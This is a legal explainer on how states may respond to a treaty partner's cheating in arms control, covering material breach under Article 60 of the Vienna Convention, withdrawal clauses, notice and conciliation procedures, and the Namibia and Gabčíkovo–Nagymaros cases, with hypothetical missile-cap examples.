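# Material Breach and Withdrawal Clauses as Legal Responses to Treaty Cheating

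## The legal choices open to a state whose treaty partner cheats

A security treaty is a written agreement in which states limit their military activity, for example by capping the number of missiles each may deploy. When one party breaks such a treaty, the others have two main options under international law. They can invoke material breach, a violation serious enough to give them the right to suspend or end the treaty. They can also withdraw under a clause of the treaty, usually after a notice period. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers how states make, apply and end treaties, sets out the rules on breach. The rules on withdrawal come mostly from the treaty itself.

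The facts are usually in dispute when these rules come into play. A government concludes, often from intelligence it does not want to publish, that its partner is secretly building or testing weapons beyond the agreed limit. The partner denies it and may make its own accusation. No court has the power to settle most arms control disputes, so the accusing government has to choose its next step without a ruling.

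### Treaties bind until a legal ground releases a party

The accusing state may not simply stop performing. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. This rule is known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under Article 42, a treaty can end, and a party can leave or suspend it, only as the treaty's own provisions or the Convention allow.

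During the negotiations, some states wanted Article 26 to cover only "valid" treaties, or treaties "regularly concluded", but the conference rejected such wording. In his report on the Convention, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), Secretary of State William Rogers explained that it might have encouraged states to stop performing before anyone had established that the treaty was invalid. According to the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), a state's attempt to leave without meeting a treaty's exit conditions has no effect. If the state stops performing anyway, it remains a party and may itself be in breach.

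Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary halted much of its share of the work on environmental grounds, and it later argued that it had suspended only the works, not the treaty. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected this distinction because Hungary had plainly shown that it was unwilling to comply with at least some of the treaty. The court added that the ecological emergency Hungary pleaded, even if real, could only have excused it from responsibility for not performing its obligations, which would have remained binding.

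A state that believes its partner is cheating therefore has to find a course that the law allows. It has four:

- It can keep performing the treaty and protest. This keeps the limits formally in place on both sides, though the state may be observing a cap that its partner ignores. The protest matters legally, because under Article 45 a state that knows of a breach and by its conduct accepts that the treaty continues can lose the right to invoke that breach later.
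- It can suspend or end the treaty for material breach. Article 60 opens this course only for violations that pass its tests, chiefly the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.
- It can take countermeasures, which are temporary and proportionate refusals to perform an obligation, meant to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The treaty stays in force, and the state resumes performance once its partner complies.
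- It can leave under the withdrawal clause. In arms control treaties this is usually a supreme interests clause, which lets a party go if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state gives notice and waits out the notice period.

A state may turn inspectors away or stop sending data either as a suspension for breach or as a countermeasure, but the two rest on different bodies of law. The International Court of Justice explained in the Danube case that the law of treaties determines whether a treaty is in force and whether a party has properly suspended it, while the law of state responsibility governs the consequences of a state's unlawful acts. A suspension pauses the treaty obligation, whereas a countermeasure leaves it in force and excuses the state's failure to perform it.

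### The Vienna Convention and the states outside it

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts codifications of international law, worked on the law of treaties for eighteen years. A conference of 110 nations then met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 and adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 23 May 1969. It came into force on 27 January 1980, after thirty-five states had joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* lists 119 parties, most recently Seychelles, which acceded in May 2026.

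Many of the states that matter most to arms control are not parties to the Convention. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United Kingdom, Russia and China are parties. The United States and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and France, India, Israel and North Korea have neither signed nor joined. The United States signed on 24 April 1970, and President Richard Nixon sent the Convention to the Senate in November 1971, but the Senate has never given its consent.

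Even for its members, Article 4 limits the Convention to treaties they conclude after it has come into force for them. The Convention does not apply to a treaty between the United States and Russia, whenever it was concluded, because the United States never joined.

The Convention's rules still apply to such treaties where they are also customary international law. Customary rules bind states because states follow them as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty containing them. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty as custom, and Article 4 preserves any rule that would apply independently of the Convention. For a state like the United States, the practical question is therefore whether a particular article records a customary rule.

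There is fairly strong evidence that the right to respond to a breach exists independently of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) concerned South Africa's mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia. The United Nations General Assembly had ended the mandate because South Africa violated its terms, although it contained no clause allowing anyone to revoke it. The judges found that a power to terminate for breach is "inherent in any mandate, as indeed in any agreement", and that it can be used without the wrongdoer's consent. The Convention was not yet in force, so the judges were describing a principle that did not depend on it.

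Herbert Briggs, a Cornell professor who had served on the American delegation at Vienna, objected that the Court produced no evidence for this general right. He also noted that the drafters had mostly declined to say which articles recorded existing law and which developed it. This is a fair criticism of the Court's method, since the passage states the principle without surveying what states had done, but it is less damaging to the rule itself. Rogers, writing in the same year for a government that had not joined the Convention, described Article 60 as recognizing a "long-standing doctrine".

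The Danube case raised the point again, because the 1977 treaty was older than either country's membership of the Convention. Hungary accepted that much of the Convention reflected custom but urged the Court to check each provision separately. Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute, argued that the articles on termination and suspension recorded older customary rules. The International Court of Justice held that Articles 60 to 62 codify existing custom "in many respects". That is a broad endorsement, but it leaves unclear which details of the three articles are custom.

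American officials have also left open how much of the Vienna Convention is custom. According to a State Department statement reproduced in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the United States regards "many of the provisions" of the Convention as customary law. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, goes further, writing that the United States generally recognizes the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom. On either wording, an American government that invokes material breach is relying on custom that the Convention records, and it can expect its partner to measure the claim against Article 60. It is still arguable how far the Convention's detailed conditions and procedural steps bind a state that never joined.

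### Suspension, termination and withdrawal in a two-party missile cap

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the three terms. States A and B sign a treaty that limits each to 100 missiles of a certain range, requires each to admit the other's inspectors, and allows either to leave on six months' notice. Five years later, A concludes that B has 130 of these missiles.

If A suspends the treaty for B's breach, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention (Foreign and Commonwealth Office text) releases both states from performing it towards each other for as long as the suspension lasts. A may build a 101st missile and turn inspectors away without violating the treaty, and B may openly exceed the cap of 100, as it had been doing in secret. Both must refrain from acts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption, though the Convention does not specify how large a build-up would count as obstruction.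 If B scraps its 30 extra missiles and A lifts the suspension, the cap applies again without new negotiation or ratification. A could also suspend only part of the treaty, for instance by closing its own bases to inspectors while still keeping to 100 missiles.

Termination releases both states from any further duty under the treaty, and they must negotiate a new one if they want the cap back. Article 70 preserves the rights and legal situations that arose while the treaty was in force, so A can still complain about the years in which B exceeded the limit. Both states also keep any duties they have independently of the treaty, but that is little help here because customary law does not limit how many missiles a state may own.

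Withdrawal means that A chooses to leave the treaty. If A gives notice on 1 January, it must still hold no more than 100 missiles and admit B's inspectors until 1 July, even though it believes that B has 130. A can also revoke the notice before then, which gives B time to change course. Helfer explains that withdrawal by either side terminates a two-party treaty for both. If states C and D were also parties, the cap would normally continue to bind B, C and D. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, A must leave all of it, so it cannot use the exit clause to escape only the inspections.

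Termination for breach and withdrawal both end a two-party treaty. Helfer nevertheless distinguishes exit under a treaty's own provisions from a response to another party's breach. For A, the distinction determines how long it must wait and what it must establish about B.

### A rule for cheating, and an exit that requires no proof

Article 60 seems to fit A's situation, since B has violated the treaty's central limit and A wants to leave because of it. Yet governments that allege cheating often leave through the withdrawal clause, which they could have used even if their partner had complied. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty this way in 2019, after years of accusing Russia of violating it. It invoked material breach to suspend its obligations for the last six months, but relied on the withdrawal clause to end the treaty. In 2020 it also left the Open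 Skies Treaty, which permits unarmed observation flights, under that treaty's exit clause while alleging Russian violations. The puzzle is why governments would choose a clause that does not mention cheating over a rule written for it.

Whether the accusation is true matters much more if A invokes Article 60 than if it withdraws. Under Article 60, A may stop performing only if B really broke an essential provision. If the 30 extra missiles turn out to be space launch vehicles that the treaty does not cover, A had no ground for suspension, and any missiles it built beyond 100 in the meantime violated the treaty. If A withdraws, the same mistake does not make its departure unlawful, because A judges for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

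The choice also affects compliance review, any process by which the parties or a treaty body examine whether a party has kept its obligations. Under Article 65, a state that claims a breach must notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons. The notice puts a disputed fact, such as whether B has 130 missiles or 100, before all the parties as the stated ground for a legal act, which gives B a reason to respond. If B objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

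Article 65 governs claims that rest on grounds in the Convention, whereas a withdrawal clause is a ground in the treaty itself, so an exit notice has to meet only the clause's requirements. Many supreme interests clauses call for a statement of the extraordinary events, but a statement is much easier to provide than proof, and it can refer to a general threat without mentioning B's conduct. The exit procedure will not expose the error if A is wrong about B, or produce a finding against B if A is right. In a treaty with many members, the remaining parties must decide whether to stay under the cap alongside a possible violator with little more than A's word to go on.

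A government that claims material breach must put its accusation to the other parties before it can act on it, while one that uses the exit clause need not. A can still publish its evidence or raise the matter in a treaty body before it leaves, as some governments do. A breach claim does not guarantee a verdict, since even the conciliation commission that the Convention provides for can only make recommendations.

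## What counts as a material breach and who may act on it

A state can rely on its partner's cheating under Article 60 only if the violation is a material breach and the state is one of those the article allows to respond. Paragraph 3 defines material breach. Paragraph 1 covers treaties between two parties, and paragraph 2 covers treaties with more. Paragraph 4 preserves any rules on breach in the treaty itself, and paragraph 5 exempts certain humanitarian provisions.

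No violation ends a treaty by itself, however serious. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who prepared the International Law Commission's drafts on the subject, treated this as a universally accepted principle. He pointed out in *Second report on the law of treaties* (Waldock, 1963) that a state could otherwise escape its promises by breaking them. Article 60 therefore entitles the injured party to "invoke" the breach, but that party may prefer to keep the treaty in force.

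### The two forms of material breach

The first form of material breach is "a repudiation of the treaty not sanctioned by the present Convention". The Convention does not define repudiation. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) summarizes a commentary in which the legal scholars Bruno Simma and Christian Tams take the term to cover every means by which a party tries to relieve itself of its obligations. The words "not sanctioned" exclude lawful exits. For example, a state repudiates a treaty if it announces, without giving a legal ground, that it will ignore the treaty's missile cap from tomorrow, but not if it gives six months' notice under a withdrawal clause.

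Secret cheating rarely takes the form of repudiation. A government that hides 30 extra missiles wants its partners to think it complies. If accused, it usually denies the facts or argues that the treaty does not cover the weapon. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor as the Commission's drafter and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued that disputing that an obligation exists is different from repudiating it.

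Most accusations of cheating therefore depend on the second form, which covers violations of any provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. In a treaty that limits each side to 100 missiles, the cap is clearly essential. The duty to admit inspectors probably is too, if the parties would not have trusted the cap without it, but a rule about the format of an annual report probably is not.

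### "Material" against "fundamental"

The Commission's drafters disagreed about how serious a breach had to be. According to Waldock, writers on the subject were divided. Some thought the innocent party needed the right to end the treaty as a sanction, because it had no international police force to turn to. Others worried that a state might allege a trivial or invented breach to get out of a treaty it had come to dislike. Past disputes gave the second group some support, since Waldock found that the denouncing state had usually decided to end the treaty for other reasons and wanted a respectable pretext, while the other party mostly contested the facts.

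Fitzmaurice leaned towards the second camp and allowed termination only for "fundamental" breach. Such a breach had to go to the root of the treaty relationship, call its continued value into question, and amount to a denial of the treaty obligation. It also had to either destroy the treaty's value for the other party, justify the conclusion that the violator could no longer be trusted to perform, or defeat the treaty's purposes.

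Waldock shared the concern about abuse but thought this definition set the bar rather high. He replaced "fundamental" with "material" because "fundamental" might suggest that only violations of a treaty's central provisions could count. A state may have agreed to a treaty only because of a clause that is secondary to its main purpose. His example was a clause requiring arbitration of disputes. If one party refuses to arbitrate, it denies the other something it regarded as a condition of joining.

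Inspection rights in arms control treaties do not themselves limit weapons, so a refusal to admit inspectors might not count as a "fundamental" breach on a narrow reading of that word. Such a refusal is much easier to call "material", since a government may accept a cap on its own missiles only because it can check the other side's.

Waldock's definition of material breach would have covered breaches of any provision to which the treaty allowed no reservations (statements by which a state excludes or modifies a provision when it joins). Where the treaty was silent on reservations, he relied on its object and purpose. The Convention dropped the first test and adopted the second.

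Some governments doubted that the test would work in practice. In a compilation of government comments by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, Ceylon objected in 1967 that it would often be difficult to determine whether a breach was "material". Waldock had quoted a nineteenth-century author, W. E. Hall, who thought it "useless to endeavour to tie the hands of dishonest states". Hall wanted only a test that a fair-minded judge could apply, and Article 60 offers roughly that. It narrows the argument to how important a provision is, but governments can still disagree about that.

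### Whether a minor violation is enough

Suppose B has 101 missiles under a treaty cap of 100, perhaps because an officer miscounted. The cap is an essential provision, so paragraph 3, read literally, makes this a material breach, because "essential" describes the provision and the paragraph sets no minimum size for the violation.

The drafting history can support either side. Waldock's 1963 text required a breach "so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside" the provision. The Convention contains no such words, which suggests that the size of the violation no longer matters. But the drafters had worked from the start to stop states from using trivial breaches as pretexts, and a literal reading would let states do so.

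According to Chatinakrob, Simma and Tams require at least a substantial violation of the essential provision. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of American foreign relations law similarly required a "significant" violation. Frederic Kirgis, an American international lawyer, took up the problem in his 1989 article "Some Lingering Questions about Article 60". The legal scholar Federica Paddeu has since observed that the Convention does not specify how grave the breach must be.

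An older arbitration also points towards a threshold. Under the Treaty of Ancón, Chile and Peru were to hold a plebiscite on the future of the disputed provinces of Tacna and Arica. Peru argued that Chile's conduct there had prevented the vote and so released Peru from its obligation. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, rejected the claim because Chile's abuses were not serious enough to frustrate the purpose of the agreement. But the ruling came decades before the Convention, so it cannot settle what paragraph 3 means.

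Another way to deal with small violations is to limit the response. A state might be entitled to respond to a single extra missile, but only with a proportionate step such as partial suspension. Simma and Tams regard proportionality as a general principle that applies here too. Mohammed Gomaa, in a 1996 book on suspension and termination for breach, argued that a state need not observe proportionality beyond the limits already in Article 60.

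A trivial violation probably does not count as a material breach, though the text of Article 60 does not settle the question. A government that invokes the article over one surplus missile risks having its own response judged unlawful. That risk is smaller where a treaty bans a class of weapon outright, because a single deployed missile then undermines the ban and is hard to describe as a counting error.

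### Who may respond

Under paragraph 1, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. Only the injured party may make this choice, and it must follow the steps for notifying the claim and settling objections.

Treaties with more parties are harder, because the innocent parties have also made promises to each other. If E cheats, A may have good reason to stop performing towards E, but B has done nothing to lose A's performance. Paragraph 2 handles this by giving different rights to three groups:

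- All the other parties, acting by unanimous agreement, may suspend the treaty in whole or in part or terminate it. They can do this between themselves and the violator only, or for everyone.
- A party "specially affected" by the breach may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, but only between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, and so towards every other party, if the treaty is of a particular character. It must be one in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance.

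Under Article 60, a single party to a multilateral treaty may therefore suspend the treaty but not terminate or withdraw from it, whether the breach affects that party directly or undermines the treaty as a whole.

Waldock's draft would have given individual states broader rights, letting any party end the treaty between itself and the violator, and withdraw altogether if the breach frustrated the treaty's purpose among the innocent parties as well. He argued that forbidding an innocent state to break off relations would come close to protecting the violator in its wrongdoing. In 1966, on a proposal by the Iraqi jurist Mustafa Yasseen, the Commission voted 12 to 1 to delete the right to withdraw. Chatinakrob explains that limiting individual states to suspension protects the stability of the treaty.

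Waldock had considered letting a two-thirds majority expel a violator but decided that this was unnecessary, since each party could end its own treaty relations with the violator. The change took that power away from individual parties, but the Convention did not add majority expulsion in its place. As a result, unless the treaty provides otherwise, the other parties can permanently exclude a violator only if they all agree.

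### Why arms control treaties fit the "radically changes" category

Fitzmaurice sorted the obligations in multilateral treaties by how far each party's performance depends on that of the others. Some are reciprocal, such as mutual trading privileges, which a state can withhold from one partner while granting them to the rest. Some are integral, as in the Genocide Convention, where each state's duty holds regardless of what others do. Some are interdependent, meaning that each party's performance depends on corresponding performance by all the others.

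Weapons limits belong in the interdependent group. A state agrees to hold no more than 100 missiles because its rivals accept the same limit. If E cheats, C cannot exceed the limit towards E alone, because any extra missile it builds also breaches what it owes A, B and D. Without a right to suspend the limit towards everyone, C would have to either keep to a limit that no longer protects it or break its promises to three states that have kept theirs. Chatinakrob, relying on Simma and Tams, lists disarmament treaties and bans on the use of particular weapons among those covered by this rule.

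A treaty does not automatically meet this condition. The condition concerns the character of the treaty, so a party does not have to show that it faces a new threat itself, but a violator could argue that the treaty lacks that character. In a treaty with a hundred members, most of them without missiles, it is less obvious that a breach by a small state radically changes every party's position. The argument for interdependence is strongest for treaties among a few armed rivals.

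### A five-party weapons cap in which one state cheats

States A, B, C, D and E agree to hold no more than 100 missiles each, to admit each other's inspectors and to exchange data every year. E secretly deploys 150 missiles. B lies within range of the extra missiles, and D is E's ally. Assume that the breach is material and that each state follows the required procedures.

| Who acts | What it may do | Which relations change |
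|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, unanimously | Suspend or terminate, in whole or in part when suspending | Their relations with E only, or relations among all five |
| B, as specially affected | Suspend in whole or in part | B's relations with E |
| A, B, C or D individually, if the cap is interdependent | Suspend in whole or in part | That state's relations with all the others |
| E | Nothing on the basis of its own breach | None |

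If all four agree, they can terminate the treaty between themselves and E. They then remain bound by the cap toward each other, while E owes them nothing under the treaty and can no longer inspect their bases. They can also end the treaty for everyone. D can block either option by refusing to agree, and a likely reason to refuse is an alliance with E.

B can act as a specially affected party without D's consent, though it gains little by doing so. It may turn away E's inspectors and stop sending E data, but it may not build a 101st missile, because it still owes A, C and D compliance with the cap.

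C can go further by relying on the treaty's interdependent character. If it suspends the whole treaty with respect to itself, it may build more than 100 missiles and close its bases to all four other states. Those states owe C nothing under the treaty while the suspension lasts. C could instead suspend only the cap and keep the inspections, which would let the others see how far its build-up went.

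C's suspension does not release A from its duties to B and D. If A also wants to exceed 100 missiles, it has to invoke E's breach for itself. If all four innocent states did so, no state would be observing the cap, but the treaty would still exist and could resume once E had scrapped its extra missiles. A state that wanted to leave permanently would need another route, normally the withdrawal clause.

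The number of parties to a treaty can be uncertain. The INF Treaty began with two parties, but several Soviet successor states took on its obligations, which raised the question of whether it still counted as bilateral.

### Provisions that protect people

Under paragraph 5, a state may not use another's material breach to suspend or end provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially provisions that forbid reprisals against protected people. Switzerland proposed this exception at the Vienna conference. Prisoners of war, for example, should not lose their protection because the government they fought for mistreated someone else.

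A cap on missile numbers falls outside the exception because it protects states from each other's arsenals. A ban on using a cruel weapon is harder to classify because it both limits armies and protects the people they would harm. Chatinakrob treats such mixed agreements as an unresolved problem.

### The Namibia opinion and the source of the right

The International Court of Justice first relied on Article 60 in its 1971 opinion on South West Africa, which South Africa governed under a mandate from the League of Nations. From 1946 to 1959, the United Nations negotiated with South Africa to continue international supervision, but South Africa refused to accept United Nations supervision. When the General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, it declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations and had "disavowed" the mandate. The Security Council later declared South Africa's continued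 presence illegal and asked the Court what legal consequences followed.

The International Court of Justice treated the mandate as an international agreement. It described the Convention's rules on breach as "in many respects" existing custom, as it later did in the Danube case, and noted that the Vienna conference had adopted them without a dissenting vote. It quoted the definition in paragraph 3 and concluded that only a material breach justifies termination. The Court read the General Assembly as having found both forms of breach, a repudiation and a violation that destroyed the object and purpose of the relationship. Fitzmaurice, by then a judge on the Court, dissented.

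One objection was that the United Nations could not have inherited a power of revocation that the League had lacked. The Court answered that the right to terminate for breach comes from general international law, so a treaty's silence does not exclude it. Anyone who claims that a treaty excludes the right must show that it does.

South Africa also argued that the General Assembly should have conducted a detailed investigation of the facts before acting. The Court thought this unnecessary, because its earlier decisions had established that South Africa refused to submit to supervision and to send reports. It called these duties "an essential part of the Mandate". This gives some support to treating inspection and reporting clauses in arms control as essential provisions, though a mandate existed for the benefit of a territory's people and supervision had a special place in it.

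The opinion is a less useful guide to disputes over secret weapons. South Africa's refusal was public, and a United Nations body with supervisory authority had acted against it. A government that accuses a rival of hiding missiles usually can't point to either an open refusal or action by such a body.

### Why Hungary's termination failed

Hungary's dispute with Czechoslovakia over the Danube dams shows how a court tests a claim of breach. The International Court of Justice noted that Czechoslovakia could have terminated the 1977 treaty for breach after Hungary abandoned its share of the works in 1989. Termination would not have advanced the project, so Czechoslovakia kept calling on Hungary to perform. In November 1991 it began building an alternative on its own territory, Variant C, which would divert the river into a bypass canal under its sole control.

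Hungary demanded that the work stop, and on 19 May 1992 it notified Czechoslovakia that the treaty would end on 25 May. Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube that October and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water before returning it to the main riverbed.

Hungary gave five grounds for its termination, including material breach by Czechoslovakia. The Court rejected all five. It found that Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992. The earlier construction was preparation, which Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned if the two governments had reached an agreement. Hungary therefore had no breach to invoke when it gave notice. Its termination was premature, and the later diversion did not make it valid.

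This rule is demanding for a government that sees a rival preparing to cheat. If a treaty bans only the deployment of more than 100 missiles, a new factory or an unusually large order of rocket engines is not a breach. Drafters can make a breach occur earlier by also banning production and flight tests. The timing matters less under a supreme interests clause, since a government may treat the preparations alone as reason enough to withdraw.

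The Court rejected several other parts of Hungary's claim:

- Hungary alleged violations of other treaties and of general international law. The Court held that only a material breach of the treaty itself can justify terminating it. Breaches of other rules may justify countermeasures.
- Hungary said that Czechoslovakia had refused to negotiate over environmental protection, as the treaty required. The Court found insufficient evidence of a consistent refusal and attributed part of the deadlock to Hungary's own suspension of works.
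- Hungary argued that both sides had repudiated the treaty by their conduct. The Court answered that mutual violations neither ended the treaty nor justified one side in ending it, though the two governments could have agreed to do so.

Hungary's notice of termination would have failed even if it had been well timed. The Court held that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate because its own earlier wrongful conduct had led Czechoslovakia to put Variant C into operation. Fitzmaurice had proposed a similar bar years earlier for a state that caused or contributed to the breach. Such a bar could matter a great deal in arms control, where the accused government often answers with accusations of its own. But the ruling rested on a causal link, so an unrelated violation by the accuser would not necessarily have the same effect.

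The International Court of Justice's press release on its 1997 judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* reports that the treaty between the two states was still in force, five years after Hungary had declared it terminated. The Court required them to negotiate how to achieve the treaty's objectives and to compensate each other for the damage they had caused.

### Whether a withdrawal clause displaces Article 60

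Paragraph 4 of Article 60 lets the parties write their own rules on breach, because it makes the general rules "without prejudice" to any provision in the treaty that applies in the event of a breach. A missile treaty might allow the other parties to exceed the cap by the same number of missiles as the violator, or require them to take an accusation to a joint commission before responding. Those provisions would still apply alongside Article 60.

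The wording of Article 60, paragraph 4 gives little support to the argument that a withdrawal clause displaces Article 60 by settling how a dissatisfied party may leave. The paragraph protects provisions that apply "in the event of a breach", whereas a supreme interests clause applies whether or not anyone has cheated. It also only preserves the treaty's own rules, without providing that they replace the general ones.

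The Namibia opinion is a stronger obstacle to reading a withdrawal clause as excluding the right to respond to breach. If that right exists outside the treaty and survives the treaty's silence, a clause on a different subject should not remove it either. The Danube judgment is consistent with this. Because the 1977 treaty had no termination clause, and the parties had not agreed otherwise, the Court allowed termination only on the grounds in the Vienna Convention. A withdrawal clause adds a ground for leaving the treaty, and removing the existing grounds would take clearer wording.

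Keeping both remedies is also useful in practice because a withdrawal clause usually does not permit suspension. If it were the only remedy, A would have to keep performing until the notice period ended. Article 60 lets A seek suspension in the meantime.

Waldock expected exit clauses to make the rule on material breach less important. Where a treaty is short or a party can end it by notice, he wrote, the injured state will usually have "a simple and uncontroversial means" of getting out. He thought the article would matter mainly for treaties with long fixed terms or no end date. This prediction about what governments would choose does not support the claim that an exit clause prevents a state from invoking material breach. The United States relied on both material breach and an exit clause against Russia in 2019.

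The parties to a treaty can exclude Article 60, for example by providing that only a treaty body may decide on a breach and its consequences. Waldock's draft would have made this the rule for treaties that create international organizations, leaving suspension or termination to the competent organ. Article 5 of the Convention, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, applies the general rules to such treaties without prejudice to the organization's own rules. An ordinary supreme interests clause does not exclude Article 60, so a party that finds its partner cheating can normally invoke the clause, Article 60, or both.

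## The notice, objection and settlement steps for a breach claim

A state that Article 60 allows to respond to a material breach may not simply announce that the treaty is suspended. Articles 65 to 68 of the Vienna Convention set out a procedure, and an annex adds conciliation for disputes the parties fail to settle. As Aljahani explains in *Legality of Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2020), the International Law Commission meant these steps to guard against the use of breach claims as pretexts.

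### Notice and the three-month wait

The claimant must first notify every other party in writing, stating the measure it proposes, such as suspending the whole treaty or only the inspections, and its reasons. Under Article 78, the notice counts only once the other state receives it. If the treaty has a depositary, a state or organization that keeps the official text and passes on communications, a party has received the notice only when the depositary has informed it.

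The other parties then have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency". Neither the Convention nor, according to Aljahani, the Commission's commentary explains what makes a case urgent. A government that has just discovered missiles within range of its capital can reasonably claim urgency, but that claim is harder to make about a violation the two sides have been discussing for years.

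If nobody objects, the claimant may carry out the measure by sending the other parties a separate instrument of suspension or termination. If none of the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it, the other parties may ask the official who delivers it for proof of authority. Under Article 68 the claimant can revoke the notice or the instrument at any time before it takes effect, so it can drop the claim if the accused state scraps its extra missiles.

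If no party objects, the claimant may proceed, so an accused government has a strong incentive to object. Article 65 does not require it to give evidence or even reasons. In a treaty with several parties, any of them may object, including an ally of the accused state.

A state does not lose its claim solely because it skipped the notice. If state A turns away an inspection team because it believes state B is cheating, and B protests, A can still invoke B's breach in reply under Article 65. That does not by itself make A's refusal lawful.

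### From objection to conciliation

Once a party objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which include negotiation, mediation, arbitration and court proceedings. They choose the means together, so the claimant cannot use this article to take an unwilling partner to court. Any settlement duties that already bind them, such as a clause that sends disputes to a compliance commission, continue to apply. Canada and New Zealand declared on joining the Convention that its settlement rules do not displace any jurisdiction the International Court of Justice has under another treaty.

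Article 66 applies if the parties have found no solution twelve months after the objection. A dispute about breach then goes to conciliation, which either side can start by writing to the UN Secretary-General. Under Article 66, a party can go to the Court without the other's agreement only in disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office text of the annex provides for five conciliators. Each side appoints two, one of whom must be a foreigner from a list that the Secretary-General keeps, and those four choose a chairman from the same list. If one side refuses to take part in the appointments, the Secretary-General makes them, so an accused state cannot stop the commission from forming. The United Nations pays the commission's expenses.

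The commission hears the parties, examines their claims and objections, and proposes a settlement. It votes by majority and has twelve months to report. The report may include conclusions about the facts and the law, but these are recommendations that either side may reject.

Conciliation is also poorly suited to a dispute about hidden weapons. Under the annex, the conciliators are "qualified jurists" with no power to enter a missile base or demand documents. They may invite other parties to the treaty to give their views, but only if both sides of the dispute consent. The commission could conclude that B has 130 missiles, or it could leave the number open and propose a compromise. Nobody in the procedure has a duty to give a binding answer. Aljahani similarly thinks that in the INF dispute, only evidence from inspections or an admission by the accused state could have confirmed a breach.

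Some states have refused even conciliation. Syria joined the Convention without accepting the annex, which sets out the conciliation procedure. Sweden objected that the settlement provisions cannot be separated from the rules they accompany, and declared that its treaty relations with Syria would not include the rules to which conciliation applies, including Article 60. Denmark and Finland took similar positions towards states that exclude Article 66.

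### One claim from notice to report

In the earlier example, a two-party treaty limits A and B to 100 missiles each. Here, both states had joined the Convention before they concluded the treaty, and A wants to suspend the treaty because it believes that B has 130 missiles.

| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2030 | B receives A's written notice, with the alleged breach and the proposed suspension | Articles 65, 67 and 78 |
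| 1 March 2030 | B objects that the 30 extra missiles are space launch vehicles | Article 65 |
| 10 April 2030 | A could have suspended the treaty from this date if B had stayed silent | Article 65 |
| 1 March 2031 | Twelve months have passed since the objection without a solution | Article 66 |
| 2 March 2031 | The Secretary-General receives A's request for conciliation | Article 66 |
| 1 May 2031 | Last day for A and B to appoint their conciliators | Annex |
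| 30 June 2031 | Last day for the four conciliators to choose a chairman | Annex |
| 30 June 2032 | Last day for the commission's report | Annex |

The report arrives almost two and a half years after the notice. It could take longer, because the Secretary-General has a further sixty days at each stage to fill any places left unfilled, and the two sides can agree to extend the deadlines for appointing conciliators. If A had instead used a withdrawal clause with six months' notice, it would have left the treaty by 10 July 2030, before it could ask for conciliation.

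It is unclear what A may do about the cap during these steps. Article 65 expressly permits the proposed measure only where no party has objected, and the Convention does not specify what happens if the commission's report fails to settle the dispute. On a strict reading, B's objection keeps A bound until B accepts a settlement, which would reward the violator. A more lenient reading would let A suspend the cap once it has gone through the steps in good faith, but A would be acting unlawfully if it were wrong about the missiles.

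In the meantime, A can take countermeasures, which do not require a material breach, as Xiouri (2020) notes in *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

### Losing the claim by accepting the treaty

Under Article 45, a state can lose a breach claim before it sends any notice. It may not invoke the breach if it has accepted the treaty's continuation through its conduct, or if it expressly agreed, knowing the facts, that the treaty remains in force. Argentina refused to accept the part about conduct, arguing that it made states renounce rights in advance.

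If A learns of B's extra missiles in 2030, never mentions them, and goes on exchanging data and hosting inspectors until 2036, B could argue that A has chosen to keep the treaty. A could still complain that B broke the cap, because Article 45 removes only the right to suspend or end the treaty over that breach.

Article 45 sets no time limit and applies only once a state is "aware of the facts". That moment is hard to date when the facts come from intelligence, because analysts may move from suspicion to confidence over several years. If A later announces that it has known about the missiles since 2030, B can use that date against A.

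A government that protests a breach but keeps urging its partner to comply could also lose its right to respond if Article 45 is read literally, because it wants the treaty to continue and so might be considered to have accepted its continued operation. Penalizing patience in this way would be perverse, and a state can protect itself by adding to its protest that it reserves its right to respond under Article 60.

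### What suspension and termination leave in place

While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 leaves the parties' other legal relations under it intact, so a party could still give notice under the withdrawal clause.

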